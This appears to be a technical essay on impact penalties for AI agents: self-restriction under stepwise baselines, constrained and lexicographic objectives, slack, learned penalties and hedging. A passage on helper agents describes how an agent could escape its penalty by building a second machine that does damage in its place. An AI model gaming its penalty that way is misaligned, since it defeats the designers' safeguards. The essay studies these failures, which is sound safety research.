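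The short route to the blue button takes eight steps. It starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three, and ends seven steps away. The penalties add up to p(γ³ − γ⁷) on the way in and the same amount on the way out. A long route of 46 steps stays at least seven steps from the red button and goes as far as 30 steps away.

Now suppose the robot can ban itself from moving south for the next 40 steps, and that doing so takes no time. Reaching the red button requires three moves south, so the ban would put it 43 steps away. The robot receives one penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ⁴³) when it imposes the ban. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because no step on the short route changes how soon it could reach the red one. With γ = 0.8, r = 100, p = 10 and λ = 1, the totals are as follows.

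| Plan | Discounted reward | Sum of penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 16.8 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Long route | 0.0 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| Ban on moving south, then short route | 16.8 | 2.1 | 14.7 |

Armstrong's robot would give up almost 4 units of reward for the ban, even though it walks the same eight steps with or without it and never prefers to go south. Unlike people who lock away their cigarettes because they expect to be tempted later, the robot expects no temptation, and the ban changes only what it could do.

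Armstrong adds up the penalties without discounting them. If they are discounted like the reward, the short route's penalty falls to about 3.1, which is still more than the ban's. The length of the ban matters more, because with a discount factor above about 0.9, a ban of 40 steps removes so much future value that the plain short route is better. Shorter bans still lower the total penalty. At γ = 0.996, the value in Turner and colleagues' experiments, a six-step ban lowers it from about 0.031p to 0.020p.

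Besides the stepwise baseline, the argument also works with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With those two baselines, the reference robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot can lower its penalty by making sure that it can never reach the button in fewer than seven steps.

In a second post two days later, Armstrong argued that the deviation measure was responsible because it depends on the agent's own options. Attainable utility and reachability are defined by a maximum over everything the agent could do, so removing an action can change them. A measure that compares two states directly, such as whether the vase is whole in both, contains no such maximum. It is an ordinary reward on states or transitions, and the agent cannot improve it by removing actions it would never take.

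Rohin Shah replied that attainable utility gives a Markov reward, and that such rewards normally make an agent time-consistent. The example is an exception only because the formal environment leaves out the ban. If the designer includes it, the state needs a variable recording whether the robot can move south, and the reward depends on that variable. Shah thought this was intuitively unwanted, so he restated the problem but did not dispute it.

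Armstrong accepted the point about the formalism but thought it changed little. One can describe a state in which pressing "south" does nothing, instead of removing "south" from the list of actions. The agent is then time-consistent by definition, since its list of actions never changes. But the two descriptions are almost equivalent, and the agent will still steer into the state where "south" does nothing.

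Shah's description is more useful for judging coherence. Once the ban is part of the state, the robot's preferences satisfy all five axioms, and it pays to get a history that it ranks higher. Unlike the robot with two discount factors, it does not reverse a plan. The payment looks like a loss only to someone who thinks the ban is worthless, as the designer does. The designer meant the reward to depend on buttons, parcels and vases, not on whether the robot had restricted its own actions. The fault is therefore that the penalty does not match its purpose.

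How much harm this does depends on the case. A commenter on Armstrong's first post suggests that self-restriction is sometimes welcome, because it might lead an agent to complete its task by gaining a narrow ability instead of general power. In the gridworld, however, the ban only removes the penalty for passing near a button and protects nobody.

### Helper agents

An agent can also lower its penalty by getting another agent to do the work. Suppose a robot starts a second machine that pursues the task while the robot stands still. The stepwise baseline compares the robot's action at each step with doing nothing, so the robot's penalty is zero from then on, even if the second machine breaks things.

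Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that, with the stepwise baseline, a helper completely undermines every impact measure, including those that track a long list of facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's. The inaction baseline is more robust because its comparison world has no helper, so anything the helper changes still counts. Armstrong claims this robustness only for "non-indexical" measures, which describe the world without referring to the agent. Attainable utility and reachability are usually indexical because they depend on what this particular agent could do, which might stay the same even as a helper gains abilities.

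One reply is that creating the helper is itself an action, and with inaction rollouts the penalty for that action includes whatever the helper would do while the robot stands still. Creating a helper would then amount to switching from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that the penalty for creating the helper has to be larger than the total the agent would otherwise incur, because the agent incurs no further penalty afterward. He also doubts that a designer could forbid helpers directly, since that would require a general definition of a helper. He calls this an unsolved problem and suspects it is unsolvable.

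Neither side had experimental evidence from the gridworlds described earlier. In Turner and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent could only move in four directions or wait, and it had nothing from which to build a helper. The argument is about what an optimal agent would do if it could build one.

### Preference for flexibility

Armstrong's robot gains by having fewer options, which is the reverse of what economists usually assume. In 1979 David Kreps published axioms for a preference for flexibility. They apply to menus, meaning sets of options from which someone will choose later. A person ranks the menus completely and transitively, and the ranking meets two further conditions:

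- A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains.
- If adding some options to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference when the menu is larger. If a bus pass is worthless to someone with a car, it is worthless to someone with a car and a bicycle.

Kreps proved that, for a finite set of options, these conditions hold exactly when the person ranks menus as if unsure of their own future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

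V(M) = Σᵢ max over x in M of Uᵢ(x)

Each i is a taste the person might have later, and Uᵢ(x) is the value of option x under that taste, already weighted by how much that taste counts.

Krakovna and colleagues' reward for future tasks has this form if its baseline is removed. The options are the plans available from a state, the tastes are the possible next tasks, and the value of the state is a weighted sum of how well the agent could do each task.

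A penalty on losses alone also fits coherent preferences, as long as the baseline is fixed. Let Vᵢ be the most the agent can achieve on auxiliary goal i from its present state, and let cᵢ be the most it could achieve from the baseline. The penalty for that goal is max(cᵢ − Vᵢ, 0), and subtracting it gives min(Vᵢ, cᵢ) − cᵢ. This is the value of the best available plan for the goal, capped at cᵢ, minus the constant cᵢ. Adding options can only raise this value or leave it unchanged.

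If the penalty also counts gains, the agent's penalty is |Vᵢ − cᵢ|. Any option that raises Vᵢ further above cᵢ then makes the menu worse, which violates Kreps's first condition. This happened when the robot with a nearly empty battery plugged itself in.

Breaking the condition does not violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which do not mention menus, and it is sometimes reasonable. The condition is plausible for people who will choose for themselves and trust their own later choices. A parent who keeps matches away from a child prefers a smaller menu because the child will be choosing. Similarly, Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent with a wrong reward might use its new abilities to avoid correction. But the designer then builds this distrust into the agent's own reward, which gives the agent a reason to limit itself even where nobody would benefit.

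Kreps's first condition and Armstrong's argument are therefore closely connected, since an agent for which a larger menu is never worse has no reason to give anything up for a smaller one. In the gridworld, whether the agent has such a reason depends on the baseline as well as on whether gains count. The table gives the penalties for the short route, using the same numbers as before. The restriction is the 40-step ban for the stepwise baseline, and a rule that keeps the red button at least seven steps away at all times for the starting-state baseline.

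| Baseline | Changes that count | Penalty without the restriction | Penalty with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Stepwise inaction | Losses only | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Starting state | Gains and losses | 10.4 | 0 |
| Starting state | Losses only | 0 | 0 |

Counting only losses does not fix the stepwise penalty, because the baseline moves with the robot. When the robot approaches the red button, its improved access becomes part of the next baseline, so walking away counts as a loss. With a fixed baseline, the robot loses nothing by passing near the button, so its penalty is already zero and restricting itself cannot lower it. This holds only if the designer calculates the baseline's abilities before the agent can restrict itself. Otherwise, a self-imposed restriction might lower cᵢ along with Vᵢ and hide a real loss.

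A penalty that counts only losses from a fixed baseline can remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself, but agents with such penalties failed either the sushi test or the off-switch test.

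## Would a constraint, a priority ordering or uncertainty about the goal serve better than a penalty?

Subtracting a penalty sets a rate at which reward makes up for damage, so an agent will accept more damage for enough reward. A designer can avoid setting a rate by capping the damage or by ranking one aim strictly above the other. A designer can also treat the penalty as a guess about a reward that nobody has managed to write down.

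### Capping the expected damage

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) observes that someone who asks a robot to move a box usually wants it to respect implicit safety constraints. A constrained Markov decision process makes such a constraint explicit. Among the policies whose expected side effects D are at most a cap δ, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected reward R.

Suppose a robot has three policies.

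| Policy | Expected reward | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | 6 | 0.1 |
| Fast route | 10 | 0.5 |

With a cap of 0.2, the robot cannot always take the fast route, but it can take it a quarter of the time and the slow route otherwise. It then breaks the vase with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 and earns 7 on average.

The penalty weight λ reappears here as a Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. For any λ ≥ 0, a policy within the cap satisfies

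R ≤ R + λ·(δ − D)

The largest value of the right-hand side over all policies is therefore an upper limit on the capped robot's expected reward. With λ = 10, the right-hand side is 2 for staying put and 7 for each route, so the limit is 7, which the mixture reaches. The multiplier is also the rate at which the robot's best expected reward rises as the cap is loosened, so raising the cap by 0.01 raises that reward by 0.1.

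But a penalty with λ = 10 does not reproduce the capped robot's behaviour. It makes the two routes tie, so the robot has no reason to mix them in the right proportion. With a slightly smaller λ the robot always takes the fast route, and with a slightly larger one it always takes the slow route.

The designer can state the cap in units of damage without knowing how large the task reward is. But the multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of damage that the cap implies, then changes from room to room. If the fast route were worth 7 instead of 10, the multiplier would be (7 − 6)/0.4 = 2.5, even though the owner and the vase are the same.

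### Why a cap on an expectation breaks independence

Suppose the robot prefers any policy within the cap to any policy that exceeds it, and otherwise prefers more reward. It then prefers the slow route to the fast one, which exceeds the cap. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the door is locked, in which case the robot stays put whatever it planned. Planning the fast route now gives an expected reward of 4 and a 0.2 chance of breakage, while planning the slow route gives 2.4 and 0.04. Both plans are within the cap, so the robot prefers the fast route. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which requires the same ranking in both cases because the locked door affects both plans equally.

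Continuity fails too. The robot prefers the mixture worth 7 to the slow route, and the slow route to the fast one. But the mixture is exactly at the cap, so replacing it with the fast route even one time in a million exceeds the cap and makes it worse than the slow route. No odds of replacement would therefore make the robot indifferent between the result and the slow route. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, credit Bowling and colleagues with finding that constrained processes violate both axioms. They trace two known peculiarities of these processes to the violations: the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

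The robot may also abandon its plan. If it finds the door open, the fast route has a breakage chance of 0.5. A robot that applies the cap again at that point switches to the mixture, so its expected reward at the start is only 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, not 4. It would give up as much as 1.2 beforehand to commit itself to the fast route, which makes it time-inconsistent by Armstrong's definition. The robot can avoid this by remembering its original calculation, but it would then run a 50% risk of breaking the vase on the grounds that the door might have been locked. That is unlikely to satisfy the owner.

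### Ranking safety above the task

A priority ordering violates only the continuity axiom. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when a list of expected utilities represents them, with the lists compared lexicographically, so that each later entry matters only if all earlier ones are tied. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, which is ordinary expected utility.

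Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition that gives exactly two entries. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. With continuity among the safe outcomes, the utilities are then

- (0, u′(o)) for a safe outcome o, where u′ is an ordinary utility function
- (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome

The expected value of the first entry is the probability of safety minus 1, so the agent maximises the probability of safety first and uses u′ only to choose between equally safe lotteries.

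For sequences of events they add a version of the memorylessness condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh used in 2022. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two entries for the rest of the sequence. If the next event is safe, doesn't end the sequence and has reward r and multiplier γ, the utility of the whole is

(u₁, (1 + u₁)·r + γ·u₂)

The probability that no disaster follows is 1 + u₁, so an event worth 2 adds only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the chance of a later disaster is 10%.

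They also prove that with lexicographic rewards, as with an ordinary reward, there is always a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. The proof assumes a discount factor below 1 for every entry, but the safety entry above is undiscounted. Discounting it to meet this condition would make a disaster next year count for less than one today.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a Markov reward rules out incomparable or incommensurable goals, and that anyone who uses one should ask whether that is appropriate. A priority ordering allows incommensurable goals, because no gain on the lower-priority goal can make up for a loss on the higher-priority one. It still rules out incomparable goals, because it satisfies completeness, meaning that any two outcomes are either ranked or tied.

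Under a priority ordering, the second goal may hardly ever matter. In the room above, only staying put has no chance of breaking the vase, so a robot that ranks the vase first never delivers anything. It would stay put even if the slow route's risk were one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people would not trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. One use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where the case for refusing every trade-off is much stronger than for a vase.

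### When a large λ acts like a priority

A penalty can imitate this ordering if λ is large enough. Let π* be the policy that ranks first when safety has priority, with reward R* and penalty D*. Another policy with the same penalty has no more reward, so it cannot do better. A policy with reward R and a larger penalty D loses to π* if

R* − λD* > R − λD, which means λ > (R − R*)/(D − D*)

With finitely many policies, this holds for all of them if λ exceeds the largest difference in reward divided by the smallest positive difference in penalty. In the robot's room that is 10/0.1 = 100. But comparing each route with staying put gives thresholds of 6/0.1 = 60 and 10/0.5 = 20, so any λ above 60 is enough. Random mixtures of the policies don't change this, because a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores.

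When an agent can choose its risk from a continuous range, there may be no finite λ large enough to keep that risk at zero. Suppose the robot can choose any chance x between 0 and 1 of breaking the vase by passing closer to it, and earns a reward of 10√x. For any λ of at least 5, the penalised reward 10√x − λx is greatest at x = 25/λ². With λ = 100, the robot accepts a 0.25% chance of breaking the vase, and it accepts some risk at every finite λ. The slope of 10√x grows without limit as x approaches zero, so a small enough risk always adds more reward than penalty. If the reward were 10x, any λ above 10 would keep x at zero.

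A penalty weight λ can reproduce the choices a priority ordering makes in one room with finitely many policies, but it can't represent the ordering's preferences, because they violate continuity. If the next room has a smaller risk or a larger reward, it may require a larger λ.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves a similar bound for a single choice. If an agent's own values for its actions can lie anywhere between −M and M, subtracting c from the values of forbidden actions guarantees a permitted choice exactly when c > 2M. If the values are unbounded, no finite c is enough. In the paper's simulated world, a network can do its own task or bring water to a thirsty person, who thanks it with a reward of 3. Even with a penalty of 100 for not bringing the water, the network chooses its own task once that task's reward exceeds 103.

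Balogh prefers a veto, which removes forbidden actions before the agent compares the others. A finite alternative is to squeeze the agent's values between 0 and 1 and add 1 for permitted actions. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to bound the task utility. A veto must account for future harm as well as immediate harm. In Balogh's world, a network that only avoids immediate harm can put off replacing poisoned water until every remaining option harms someone.

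### Putting the task first, with some slack

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) reverses this order, ranking the task first and side effects second. It deals with damage that is undesirable but not catastrophic, such as a robot dirtying a rug as it pushes a box across a room. With a strict ordering, the robot would protect the rug only when doing so added no time to the task. The paper therefore allows slack, a maximum loss of task reward that the agent may accept to reduce side effects.

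If the designer knows which actions cause damage, they can easily compute the smallest slack that avoids it by solving the task with and without those actions and taking the difference in expected reward. In the first example of the parcel and the vase, the short path had an expected reward of about 9.5 and the detour about 9.1, so the slack is about 0.4. If no damage-free solution exists, a person has to choose the slack. The method will give up as much task reward as the slack allows, even for a tiny reduction in the penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that giving up another quarter of the task reward to reduce the penalty by three units may not be worthwhile.

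Slack has its own conflict with the axioms. Suppose it is 2, and there are three routes.

| Route | Task reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 |
| Medium | 8.5 | 2 |
| Careful | 7 | 1 |

If the robot compares the routes two at a time, it prefers medium to fast, and careful to medium, because each time the slower route is within the slack and does less damage. But it prefers fast to careful, because careful falls short by 3, which is more than the slack allows. These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity.

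Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best policy in the whole environment. The robot then accepts any route worth at least 8 and takes the medium one. If the fast route is closed, the minimum drops to 6.5 and the robot takes the careful one. So the robot does more damage when the fast, destructive route is open, even though it never uses that route. A fixed penalty for damage can't have this effect, because each route's score doesn't depend on the other routes.

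### Learning the penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the agent knows nothing about its side effects in advance. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again with the learned penalty as its second objective. They compared several kinds of feedback:

- exact penalties for randomly chosen actions
- a person's approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions
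- corrections, where a person watches and stops the agent when it does something unacceptable
- demonstrations of the whole task
- the agent's own exploration in a simulator that reports penalties

The tests used two tasks on 15-by-15 grids. In one, the agent pushed a box across a floor with vulnerable surfaces, and in the other, it drove past puddles and pedestrians. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced the damage considerably after about 500 answers. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about states that the person never visited. Approval also has a weakness when some damage is unavoidable, because a person who rejects every harmful action doesn't show the agent which harms are minor and which are severe.

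The agent also learned less well when its description of its state left out the type of floor, because it couldn't distinguish places where an action was harmless from places where the same action was harmful. Feedback doesn't help if a rug covers the whole floor. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a person alter the room, for example by removing the rug, if the damage this prevents outweighs the effort and expense.

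### The penalty as a hedge

A penalty need not express a dislike of change. It may instead insure against an error in the task reward. Suppose a designer gives equal probability to two candidates for the owner's true reward. Both give 10 for a delivery, but one ignores the vase and the other subtracts 12 if it breaks. The average of the two is 10 for a delivery minus 6 for a broken vase, which are the numbers this example has used from the start. In general, if candidate i has probability pᵢ and subtracts hᵢ per unit of deviation d, then

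Σᵢ pᵢ·(R − hᵢ·d) = R − (Σᵢ pᵢ·hᵢ)·d

So λ is the expected harm per unit of deviation. An average of reward functions is itself a reward function, so an agent that maximises that average satisfies the axioms if the candidate functions and their probabilities are fixed.

Averaging over candidate goals does not always make the agent cautious. If the owner is as likely to gain 12 from getting rid of the vase as to lose 12, the two cancel and there is no penalty. Averaging produces a penalty only if changes are more often bad than good, or if the bad ones do more harm than the good ones do good. Amodei and colleagues made the same assumption when they argued that a room may already reflect what people want. The candidate goals must also share a common scale, as people's utilities must in Harsanyi's weighted sum.

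In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) show how uncertainty about other agents' goals leads to a weighted sum over those goals. In their example, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it crosses, which blocks a beaver and a raccoon. Each plan's score is the total weight of the animals' goals that it makes impossible. With every weight set to 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3, while a plan that cleans up some of the oil scores 1. If each weight is instead the probability that a particular agent and goal will come next, the score is the probability that the next agent cannot reach its goal.

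Klassen and colleagues also suggest that the weights could measure how important it is to leave others free to choose, even if nobody expects them to use that freedom. This reading keeps the same formula but treats the penalty as a preference rather than a hedge.

The two readings lead to different behaviour when the agent can learn more. Suppose every route breaks the vase. A hedging robot that can't learn more delivers the parcel, for an expected value of 10 − 6 = 4. If it could first find out whether the owner cares about the vase, it would deliver for a value of 10 if the owner doesn't care, and stay put for 0 if the owner does, since delivering would then be worth 10 − 12 = −2. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected value rises to 5, and the robot should be willing to give up as much as 1 to find out. A robot whose own preferences count a broken vase as a loss of 6 has no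 reason to ask. A designer who means the penalty as a hedge should therefore let it change as the agent learns, which a fixed λ does not allow.

### Asking people, or reading the room

In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed that the agent ask a person directly. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the method, the agent treats every feature of the environment it is unsure about as locked. If it can do the task without changing a locked feature, it does so. If not, it asks the person about a few of them, chosen to minimise regret, and then plans again. In a 2020 extension, the agent stops work if it finds that side effects are unavoidable.

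Until someone answers, this approach works like a cap of zero on uncertain changes. It requires no λ, but it does not weigh the length of a detour against the probability that anyone minds the change. A robot would take a three-mile safe route without asking whether it could use a shorter one. The agent also has to know which features are in doubt. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that agents often lack this knowledge, and that stopping is unsuitable when the agent should finish the task while limiting the damage.

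In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues propose that a robot can learn what people want from the state of its environment. People have usually been acting in a place before the robot arrives, so the way they left it is evidence of their preferences. The robot assumes that someone has acted for a while from an earlier, unseen state, and infers which preferences would have led to the present one.

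A vase that is still whole on a busy path suggests that people have been walking round it. Suppose an owner who didn't care about the vase would have a one-in-two chance of breaking it on each trip, an owner who cared would never break it, and the owner has made three trips. If the robot starts from even odds, the probability that the owner cares rises to 1/(1 + 1/8) = 8/9. The expected harm of breaking the vase rises from 6 to 12 × 8/9, or about 10.7, so the robot no longer delivers the parcel if every route breaks the vase.

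Unlike the inaction baseline, which penalises changes of every kind, this method can avoid harmful side effects and still allow good ones. It can also identify tasks the robot should take on. But the inference depends on a model of how people behave and how long they have been in the environment. It also provides little information about things people have had no chance to affect. A vase on a shelf nobody can reach would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, so finding it intact wouldn't change the odds that people care.

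### Counting other agents' future rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the penalty with a share of what others can achieve afterwards. The agent is uncertain which value function V describes the future of those others, and gives each one a probability P(V). On reaching a final state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The agent's own reward has a weight of α₁, so α₂/α₁ corresponds to λ. Unlike attainable utility, this reward depends on what other agents can do, so it can count a loss that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged, provided that the list of value functions includes one for whoever suffers the loss.

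In one test, two agents acted at the same time. Each had to make a box, using a workshop with a single key. With α₁ = 1, the first agent's behaviour depended on α₂ as follows.

| α₂ | First agent | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

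The thresholds are exchange rates between the two agents' rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, while waiting lowers the first's by 8 and raises the second's by 8. The total reward is the same in the last two rows, so beyond a certain point more consideration only shifts reward from the first agent to the second.

The choice of formula also affects what the agent does. In another example, an agent can move a doll that six agents want to play with in turn. If the agent maximises the average future reward, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it maximises the worst case, it places the doll to suit whoever is furthest away. A third formula gives no credit for improvements on the starting state, so the agent doesn't move the doll, because doing so would hurt one of the others.

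All these formulas assign a fixed number to each final state, so they are ordinary rewards and satisfy the axioms. They can still encourage bad behaviour. If others will do badly after the agent finishes, finishing lowers the agent's reward, and it can avoid this loss by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there is no discounting, every step reduces the agent's reward and the agent can always reach a final state. They leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from, and how to compare agents whose rewards have very different scales.

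### Does caution have to obey the axioms?

Some kinds of caution do not look like preferences over results. A designer may want an AI not to swing an election towards either candidate. No ranking of the two results expresses this, since completeness requires one to be at least as good as the other. The designer may also distrust maximisation itself, because the action with the highest score may be the one that best exploits an error in the reward. A quantilizer instead picks at random from, say, the top tenth of a set of ordinary actions, which is meant to produce a safe spread of behaviour rather than the highest expected score.

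The election case does not require giving up the axioms. If preferences are over pairs of an action and an outcome, the designer can subtract the same amount for interfering, no matter who wins. This is the coherent form v(o) − c(a) discussed earlier.

A preference for randomising is harder to defend. Suppose an agent does not know whether the owner wants the hall lamp on or off, and values each action by its expected reward under whichever of these two goals gives the lower result. If the right setting earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the agent values either setting at 0, but it values letting a coin toss decide at 1/2, because the expected reward is 1/2 under both goals. It will give up almost 1/2 in reward for the toss. Once the coin has landed, the lamp is on or off, which the agent again values at 0, so it will give up more reward for another toss.

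The agent keeps paying because it takes the worst case after averaging over the coin. The worst-case formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues takes the worst case separately for each final state, so a lamp set by a coin is also worth 0, and the agent pays nothing. A designer can therefore be very pessimistic without violating independence. The case for coherence is strongest for capable agents, which have more opportunities to make such trades and, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned, may try to change a goal that is not a utility function. For a quantilizer, it may be reasonable to accept less expected reward in return for protection against a badly wrong reward.

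### The case for keeping the sum

Defenders of the additive penalty can point out that it is a single number at each step, which any standard training method can use. Constrained agents may need randomness or a record of their history, and Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic optimisation remains challenging. A designer can also use a penalty to enforce a cap on damage, raising λ when the damage is above the cap and lowering it when the damage is below.

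A separate penalty may also be easier to learn than a complete reward. Naiff and Goel argue that overestimating an action's impact is the safer error, because it mostly just makes the agent perform worse. They also expect people to agree more about how much an action changes the world than about whether the change is good. Two people who disagree can each rate the impact, and the agent can use the higher rating. But overestimating impact is safer only where inaction is safe, which it is not for a car on a motorway. Using the highest rating also makes the agent more likely to be paralysed as more people rate its actions.

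Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a summed penalty, adapted to their setting with a weight of 0.8, and their results give the defenders only partial support. The sum sometimes did about as well as an ideal agent when the agent using it had perfect information about side effects. It did poorly with a penalty model learned from random queries, however many queries the agent made, while the priority method did well with the same kind of feedback. The comparison is not quite fair to the sum, because the original penalty relied on assumptions that did not hold in these tests. The results suggest that a sum may work well if designers know how bad the damage is, but that a priority with slack works better with a rough estimate.

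Shakerinava and colleagues name two advantages of expected utility that also favour some sums of reward and penalty. First, it reliably compares suboptimal policies, which matters because training rarely finds the best one. A cap alone does not rank two policies that both exceed it. Second, expected utility lets designers specify a reward without knowing how the environment works. A fixed penalty for a broken vase shares this advantage, since the owner can set the amount before the robot has seen the room, but an attainable-utility penalty does not, because it varies with the environment.
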